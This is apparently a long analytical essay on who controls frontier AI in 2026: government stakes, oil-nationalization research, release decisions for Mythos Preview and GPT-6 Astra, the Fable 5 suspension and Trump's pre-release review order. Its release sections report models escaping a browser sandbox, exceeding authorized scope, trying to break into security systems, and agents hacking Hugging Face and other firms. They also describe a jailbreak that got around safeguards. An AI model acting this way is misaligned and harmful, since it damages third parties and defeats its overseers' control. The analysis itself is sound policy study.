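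Two deals from 2025 show that control may depend little on the size of a stake. In August the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government received a golden share. The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

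The Intel deal also shows how much a president can do without formally seizing a company. On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. By 22 August Tan had agreed to the government's stake and kept his job. An agreement made under such pressure is legally voluntary, but a president's personality probably affects whether he applies the pressure.

Some people therefore argue that nationalization of AI is already under way, though no law or order uses the word. On this view, the government gains influence by taking stakes in chipmakers, subsidizing factories, and writing its demands into contracts, such as Hegseth's requirement that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". A company that depends on federal money may have to do what the government wants, even if the government doesn't own it.

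Control can indeed grow by small steps, but the Anthropic dispute is evidence that it has not gone very far. Anthropic refused the department's terms, lost its defense business, and raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares less than nine months later. The threat of losing government contracts gives officials much less power over a company that can replace the money from private customers and investors. The threat would be more effective against a smaller developer, or against one that needed federal permission to build its data centers.

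### The case against government control

Supporters of public ownership have two serious arguments. One is that AI companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and if the public bears the risks, it should share the gains. The other, which Aschenbrenner makes, is that no single chief executive should command systems this powerful. Hegseth made a version of it when he said that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces.

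But a government that owns a developer no longer has to persuade an outside company to cooperate. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. A manager at a state-owned developer who objected would be disobeying their employer. The law would still limit the government, but Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Public ownership therefore adds accountability only if legislators and courts can supervise what officials do with the system.

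Government ownership could also weaken regulation. When an agency delays an unsafe model, the company loses money, and so does the government if it owns half the company. A 5% stake creates a much smaller conflict of interest. Giving the shares to an independent fund with no voting rights and no contact with regulators would reduce the conflict further. These objections are much stronger against full control than against a small stake held by such a fund.

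Taking control of a developer would also make more depend on one person, as a merged national project would. A president who directly controlled the leading developer could order a risky release or training run without convincing its board.

### Who seizes companies?

Research on who starts wars provides little evidence about which governments take over companies. Research on oil nationalizations is more relevant. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments are more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. The pattern held when they compared each country only with itself over time.

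A simple example shows why prices and institutions might matter. Suppose a private company earns a yearly profit of π and pays the government a share t of it. The government could seize the company and keep everything, but state managers would earn only a fraction e of the private profit. Seizure would also bring a one-time cost K from lawsuits, sanctions and lost investment. A ruler who looks n years ahead and cares only about money gains from seizure when

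n(e − t)π > K

If the government already receives half the profit (t = 0.5), state managers would earn 80% as much profit as the current ones (e = 0.8), and the ruler looks five years ahead, he gains 1.5 times the yearly profit (1.5π) before costs. With a cost of $15 billion, seizure is profitable once yearly profit exceeds $10 billion. If weak courts halved the cost, that threshold would fall to $5 billion.

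Paasha Mahdavi's *Why Do Leaders Nationalize the Oil Industry?* (2014) emphasizes the leader's own calculation more. He found that leaders are most likely to nationalize when oil prices are high, when foreign retaliation is unlikely, and in nondemocratic systems where few people can restrain them. Retaliation is less likely when many countries are nationalizing at once, because companies and their home governments cannot easily punish them all.

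That result makes the finding about prices harder to interpret, because many seizures happened in the 1970s, when prices were high and oil-producing countries were also copying one another. Every country faces roughly the same world price, so the period from 1960 to 2006 supplies only 47 yearly prices, however many countries are in the data. Comparing each country with itself over time does not separate the effect of prices from that of a worldwide wave of seizures. The link with weak institutions is more convincing, because institutions differ between countries in the same year. It also agrees with the finding in research on war that leaders whom nobody can punish take more risks.

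Some of the formula's numbers change for AI. Unlike an oil field, AI researchers can leave after a seizure. If they did, state managers might earn only 40% of the private profit. If the government receives a fifth of the profit in tax, and the five years and $15 billion cost stay the same, seizure would pay only if yearly profit exceeded $15 billion.

If the government owns a stake in the company, it gets more of the profit without driving researchers away. A 5% stake would give it 24% of the profit and raise the threshold to about $19 billion. A 50% stake would give it 60%, more than it could earn by running the company itself, so it would have no financial reason to seize the company. On this reasoning, public stakes make later nationalization less likely.

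However, governments may want AI for reasons other than money. Hegseth wanted Claude without restrictions, and nothing in the dispute suggests that he wanted Anthropic's profits. The oil seizures also mostly affected foreign companies, which gave leaders a popular nationalist cause, whereas the leading AI developers in the US are American companies with American shareholders.

Even so, the oil research predicts seizures of AI developers better than the war research does, because it covers the seizure of valuable companies rather than the use of force between states. It suggests that the risk of seizure rises as AI becomes more profitable and is greatest where courts and legislatures are weak. In the United States, negotiated stakes and pressure through contracts are therefore more likely than outright seizure. But the oil research is less useful for predicting what a particular president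 will do, and it would not have predicted that Hegseth would punish Anthropic when he could have changed suppliers.

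## Releasing a model known to be dangerous

On 7 April 2026, while suing the government over Hegseth's designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had similar abilities, and within the month it had shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In all three cases the executives knew about a danger beforehand because their own staff had tested for it.

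### Three decisions

Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that the same skills help people who repair software and people who attack it. It therefore gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to using it for cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

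*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the group of partners began with 12 companies and soon took in about 40 more. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organizations, which officials approved, and then added about 50 to the list. Limited access was hard to enforce. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. It also argues that holding the model back could help only for a while, since other developers would soon have similar models.

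OpenAI had one by August. On the 7th, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical," the highest level of danger in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

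- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In one test, Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In another, OpenAI gave it 20 recently disclosed flaws to exploit, and it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

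Two days after the rating, OpenAI began releasing what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its most capable broadly deployed model. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. Other users got a version with extra safeguards. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and added monitors that can stop a task and classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a model receives and produces. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

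OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get at least one harmful request past Astra's refusals 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account checks may catch what the model accepts, so the actual risk is probably much lower. But OpenAI was still accepting some risk when it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

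The danger with GPT-6.1 Astra was instead that it might take actions nobody had permitted. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Good behavior in one version evidently did not guarantee it in the next, since OpenAI had praised the first Astra for its restraint four weeks earlier. In simulated tests with tempting security systems nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into them 56% of the time, and the first Astra never had.

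| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger | Skilled cyberattacks by users | Skilled cyberattacks by users, or by the model acting alone | A model that exceeds its instructions |
| Decision | Partners only | Broad release, with the strongest cyber functions for testers | No public release in October |
| What the company can undo | Partners' access | Users' access, or particular functions | The refusal |
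| What it cannot undo | Attacks by anyone who got in | Attacks by anyone who beat the safeguards | The lost time |

Giving a model only to trusted customers is a sensible way to limit misuse, because a customer such as a bank's security team is unlikely to use it to attack anyone. It works less well for a model that oversteps its instructions, because the model could do so while working for an honest customer. OpenAI warned in September that unauthorized actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore protected the public from the model's general use, but not from what it might do while OpenAI's staff used it.

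### Who may approve a release

Neither Anthropic's system card nor OpenAI's announcement about Astra names the person who made the decision. The companies' safety frameworks show who had the power to make it.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's agreement. A board committee can review the decision, which stands unless the board reverses it.

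OpenAI's directors used a stronger power than that in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Formally, he resembles the leader of what Weeks calls a machine, whom other insiders can remove, but the directors learned that they might lose the company if they removed him.

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it first reduces the risk enough, but it must also have adequate safeguards while the model is still in development. This second requirement helps explain why the company slowed its own work in August, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The other reason was that in July, during a cyber test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large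 training run until 28 August.

Under Anthropic's rules, specialists write up what a new model can do, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the results change the company's published risk assessment. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and that officer decided together whether to deploy a model. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors.

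None of these rules required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. In a footnote to the system card, the company states that its policy did not require the restriction, and elsewhere it concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. Dario Amodei and his colleagues could have released the model without breaking any of the company's written commitments, so their decision to withhold it is better evidence of their judgment than a refusal required by a rule would have been.

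The delay is weaker evidence that the executives were unusually cautious. Nine weeks later they released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. OpenAI also held Astra back, strengthened its safeguards and then released it. Both companies delayed a dangerous model until they thought it was safe enough to release, so replacing one chief executive with the other might have affected when the models were released more than whether they were.

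However, the person deciding whether a model is "safe enough" has a lot of discretion. Anthropic admits that its judgments of what models can do increasingly depend on opinion rather than clear test results, and that it found mistakes in its evaluations of Mythos late. At both companies, executives who want to sell the model also decide whether the danger is acceptable. With evidence this vague, Greenstein would expect their personalities to matter more.

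### Who suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and took it offline on 12 June because of a government order. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners.

The trouble began when Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call Jassy had already scheduled with the White House. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, reports instead that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

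The next day Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, cyber director Sean Cairncross and others to choose a response. At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Amodei argued in three calls that officials had misunderstood the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that Amodei refused the request and that the administration then acted reluctantly.

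Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the rule covered the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

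Lutnick gave the order, but the decision seems to have come from a small group around him and Bessent. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Trump's role is unclear. Axios (2026) reports that when he was asked a week later whether he saw Anthropic as a security threat, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." His answer is consistent with approving the order but does not show that he gave it.

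### Why officials acted

Officials gave the jailbreak as their reason, but it seems too small to explain the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

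Officials may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who says officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The organizations Anthropic had added to its partner list included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

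The order's ban was based on nationality, which supports this explanation. Such a ban makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak, which American criminals could use as easily as foreign ones, but more sense as a response to foreign access. However, export controls may have been the fastest power available, and Kessler insisted that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

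The dispute lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases, according to his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (2026).

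### What a government veto changes

Before June, if an American chief executive decided to release a model, only his own colleagues were likely to stop him. Amodei had told the government about Fable several times before the launch, and a source close to the company says officials did not object. Three days after the launch, the government overruled him. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation, but this time it complied and negotiated. Fable was back in less than three weeks, while the lawsuits over the designation were still going on in November.

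A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, shut Fable down within five hours of receiving the letter.

A second decision-maker reduces risk only by catching dangers that the first one misses. Suppose executives would approve 20% of the models that are too dangerous to release, and officials would independently miss half of those. Then 10% of the dangerous models would get through. If officials depend on the company's own tests and make the same mistakes, the figure stays close to 20%. Officials may also block safe models, and they have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for an attack but hardly notice a delayed product.

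The order also changes the executives' incentives. A company that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, but going ahead in defiance of Lutnick's letter could bring criminal penalties. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners after a similar government request.

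That makes executives more accountable than they were before, but only to a few officials with no published standard. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." An executive who cannot predict what officials will object to may put more effort into staying on good terms with them than into making his models safer. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process for government review before release, which might make officials' objections easier to predict.

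### Overconfident chief executives

The statistics on war include nobody like Altman or Amodei, but economists have asked similar questions about people who run large companies. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate have given the most influential answers.

Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident chief executives by how the executives handled their stock options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Most chief executives already have their careers and much of their wealth tied to one company, so once the shares have risen far enough, a careful one should use his options and invest the money elsewhere. They counted executives as overconfident if they instead kept valuable options until the last year. An executive might also keep them because he has good news that outsiders lack, but the executives in the sample did not, on average, profit from waiting.

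*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) applied this measure to 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. The odds of buying another company in a given year were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other chief executives had a 10% chance of doing so, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 15.5%. Investors also reacted worse to overconfident chief executives' deals. The buyer's share price fell by about 0.9% when they announced one, compared with 0.12% for the others.

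The effect was largest when the company could pay without raising money from outside. This fits the argument about accountability, because a chief executive with plenty of cash doesn't have to persuade skeptical investors. An AI executive is in a similar position when he can release a model without convincing anyone outside the company.

Later research confirms that overconfident executives take more risks, but it does not show that those risks are always bad. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh studied American companies from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident leaders had more volatile share prices, spent more on research, and obtained more patents and more patent citations. The gains in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. AI is surely one of these, so investors may have good reason to back leaders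 who underestimate what could go wrong.

Boards seem able to restrain overconfident chief executives. After accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and stock exchanges began to require more independent directors. Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda found in 2015 that after these changes, overconfident chief executives cut investment, took less risk and made better acquisitions. Their study comes closer to testing accountability than Weeks's regressions do, because the rules changed while many of the leaders stayed the same. But other things also changed in those years, including investors' enthusiasm for technology companies.

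### Chief executives who served in the military

The findings on military service are less consistent. Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman, in *Military CEOs* (2015), found that chief executives who had served invested less, were less likely to be involved in fraud and did better when their industries were in trouble. The estimated reduction in fraud was as much as 70% of the average rate.

People who choose to join the military may already differ from those who don't. To address this problem, Benmelech and Frydman used chief executives' birth years, since men who came of age during the Second World War or the Korean War were far more likely to serve, whatever their character. Most studies of heads of state can't address it as well. The method's weakness is that men born in different years also grew up in different economies, and some lived through the Depression as children.

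By contrast, Malmendier, Tate and Jon Yan had found in 2011 that chief executives with military experience borrowed more heavily, which is a riskier way to finance a company. Borrowing and investment are separate choices, so both studies could be right, but together they do not support a simple claim that military service makes executives careful.

Research on war and research on companies have similar findings about confidence. Leaders who expect more from a war accept fewer settlements, and chief executives who expect more from an acquisition buy more companies. The findings on military service seem to conflict, since Horowitz and Stam linked leaders' service without combat to starting conflicts, while Benmelech and Frydman linked chief executives' service to lower investment.

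Experience of harm may explain part of the difference. Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau (2017) studied natural disasters in the places where chief executives grew up. Executives who had lived through disasters with few deaths later ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had lived through the deadliest were more cautious. This resembles the finding about combat. Many of Benmelech and Frydman's executives had served during major wars.

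For the executives who now decide on AI releases, the finding on overconfidence is more useful than the one on military service. Only 6.2% of chief executives of large American companies had served in the military by 2006, down from 59% in 1980, so service would not distinguish many of them. Overconfidence might, but nobody can yet measure it in Amodei with Malmendier and Tate's method, because that requires years of records of what an executive did with his stock options, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026.

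The acquisitions they studied also differ from a model release in who is harmed. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a bad acquisition, and they can sell their shares or replace the chief executive. If Astra helped someone attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people with no vote at OpenAI. An executive who misjudges a release therefore gets less warning from investors than one who overpays for a rival.

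## The president's order on reviewing models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before their release. Twelve days earlier he had called off the signing of a nearly identical text about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. These two decisions are good evidence about how much a leader's disposition matters, because little else changed between them.

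Both texts grew out of worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. After Anthropic announced the model in April, Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about those abilities (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Officials then spent weeks negotiating a draft with one another and with the companies.

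### Two versions of one order

In both versions, a developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose cyber abilities exceeded a threshold based on classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency would decide. The developer could then give federal agencies early access to the model and help them choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it next.

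The unsigned draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable change is that agencies must also consult the commerce secretary. In both texts, the period comes before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe it as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait longer.

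Both versions also contain the same clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pushed for that clause and secured a voluntary framework. Sacks may have done so, but the clause and the voluntary framework were already in the draft Trump refused to sign in May, so they cannot explain why Trump signed in June.

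The shorter period does matter. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein relay Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had gone through a full review, the government would have been reviewing about six at once with a 90-day period, but about two with a 30-day period. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

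Sacks also wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a large jump in cyber abilities, not routine updates. The order doesn't include that limit and leaves the choice of models to the NSA's director. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute said officials could "weaponize" this discretion against companies they are fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

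### Who called the president

Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump. Officials briefed him on the draft the week of the ceremony. According to a Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), he told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter review. He began to object on the night of Wednesday 20 May. The next morning he phoned Trump without telling White House staff and "derailed it," according to a senior official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

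Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews would slow them down and help China catch up. He feared that even minor updates would have to wait, and that a later administration would make the process compulsory. The drafters answered that minor updates would not be delayed and that the order would not bind later presidents. The second answer is weak, because a later president who wanted compulsory reviews could impose them more easily if the tests and staff already existed.

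News reports conflict on whether Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke with Trump before or after he postponed the signing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says they spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he announced his decision. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, reports that they and Sacks persuaded the White House with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. But one of the Post's sources says the two executives' calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after the postponement.

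Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both support that later timing. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign," and that Meta gave the same order of events for Zuckerberg. Both had reason to deny killing a safety measure, but they did so publicly, while the people who contradict them are anonymous. The evidence that Sacks changed Trump's mind is much stronger than the evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg did. If Musk and Zuckerberg called in the afternoon, they could still have made Trump less willing to reschedule.

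The account of Sacks's call comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom had wanted the order and had a reason to blame an outsider. Four people familiar with the planning also told Cai and colleagues that Trump postponed the event partly because several chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people.

The AI industry was divided. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had publicly supported working with the government on safe releases, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favored the voluntary system. Both companies already limited access to their strongest cyber models, so a review would probably have burdened them less than a company planning an immediate public release. Other industry officials wanted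 to cut the 90 days to 14.

### How the order came back

After the cancellation, a White House official said the order was postponed rather than abandoned and thought Trump might still approve it with small changes, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which cites Politico. Wiles, Bessent and the cyber director, Cairncross, then worked to revive it. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relies on unnamed sources, describes a meeting on Monday 1 June that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the 30-day version that night because he felt enough of the industry supported it. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day without a ceremony.

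Only Trump could sign the order, but its content depended on several other people. Sacks and the companies objected to the 90-day period, while Wiles and Bessent kept the proposal from being dropped. Executives at some of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful.

His refusal was also easy to reverse, whereas a president persuaded by a phone call to launch an attack cannot undo it. The 60-day deadline for designing the review process moved by twelve days, from 20 July to 1 August.

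### Disposition, access and China

One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation." His record supports this. He repealed President Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed another order meant to curb state AI laws. But he presumably disliked regulation just as much when his staff sent out the invitations and when he signed the revised order, so this dislike cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind twice.

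Trump's dislike of regulation does explain why both versions of the order were voluntary, even though Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to require testing. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release. Officials may have proposed a voluntary order because they knew Trump would reject a compulsory one. If so, his dislike of regulation shaped the draft before he read it, and a researcher who looked only at the signing would underestimate how much that dislike mattered.

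Comparing Trump with Biden also suggests that disposition matters. Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, though it relied heavily on voluntary commitments too. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, was Biden's vice president and would probably have kept that order. The comparison isn't exact, because Biden issued his order before any model had Mythos's abilities, but those abilities were, if anything, more reason for a president to require testing.

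Personal access explains the timing better, since Trump reversed himself within hours of Sacks's call. A call's effect also depends on what the leader already thinks. As with former rebels and the bomb, the same influence changes the likely outcome most when the decision could go either way. A call that tripled the odds of a refusal would raise a 50% chance to 75%, but a 95% chance only to about 98%. According to Axios, Trump was "not keen" on the May draft, so he may have needed little persuasion from Sacks.

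Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded in May that American AI policy depended on whoever had talked to Trump last. The June meeting fits that view less well, because its outcome looks more like a bargain. Sacks took part together with Wiles and Bessent, and the result lay between the drafters' 90 days and the 14 that some in the industry wanted. Access to a leader matters most when one side talks to him without the other side knowing.

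Trump said his reason was competition with China. He told reporters on 21 May that the United States was ahead, that he didn't want to endanger its lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker." His explanation is the only one that doesn't depend on an anonymous source, but it may be incomplete, because leaders rarely say when a friend has talked them out of something.

However, some officials also used the rivalry to argue for a review, saying that without one, China could turn new American models against the United States. According to WIRED, Bessent also needed a domestic order before he could explore a similar arrangement with Beijing. The rivalry may explain why Trump preferred a shorter review, but it hardly changed in twelve days, so it does not explain why he accepted Sacks's conclusion in May but his staff's in June.

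Trump's dislike of regulation seems to have kept the order voluntary, and Sacks's access to him probably changed the signing date and how long the review could last. China mattered mainly because each side could use it to persuade Trump. Most research on leaders who start wars measures the leaders' traits and whether insiders can remove them. It doesn't record who reached a leader on the morning of a decision, which can matter a great deal when the leader is undecided.

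### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing under the new review process, his administration sent the licensing letter that took Fable 5 offline. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, who had revived the voluntary order, also helped choose that response. The letter is hard to explain if the president's dislike of regulation decides everything, unless officials kept him out of the decision.

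Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. The Fable letter fits that warning well and supports their argument that opponents of a modest review might end up with something harsher. But signing the May draft on time would not have prevented the letter, because agencies would still have been designing the review when Amazon reported the jailbreak.

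### Self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

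The signatories promised controls on dangerous abilities and behavior, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to receive reports from the team and the evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

| | May draft | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | The company and an outside evaluator |
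| Time allowed before release to other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | None specified |
| Can the government compel a company to take part? | No | No | No |

The accord covers more risks than the June order, including biological and chemical ones, but it gives the government no early access to models. When asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said the chief executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. One would expect such an accord from a president who dislikes regulation, even after a summer of serious incidents.

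His next step is harder to interpret. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it also includes Vance and Bessent. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, infrastructure providers and religious groups. These consultations could give people outside the industry a regular way to reach the president's advisers, though they would not stop anyone from calling him directly.

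The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). In one minor incident he cited, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. But if Trump accepted mandatory reporting, he would go further than the draft he had rejected as a possible "blocker." That would be strong evidence that events and advisers can override his dislike of regulation.

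The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with Clayton. The department's memorandum says prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they seek charges in such cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Two officials who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche lead the task force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Coordination could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives a well-connected executive fewer people to persuade.

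Frazier and Rozenshtein thought a stable policy would have to come from Congress. Democrats won majorities in November's elections and may investigate how AI companies have dealt with the administration. But to pass a law on reviewing models, they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

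## Striking a rival's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. This seems to have been the first time any military deliberately attacked commercial data centers from the air.

Governments might one day also bomb data centers to stop a rival from building a dangerously powerful AI system. That would be a preventive strike, an attack meant to keep a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. No government has acknowledged making one against AI. The attacks of 2026 are good evidence of how little it takes to wreck a data center, but evidence about which leaders would order a preventive strike has to come mostly from attacks on nuclear programs.

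### What Iran hit, and why

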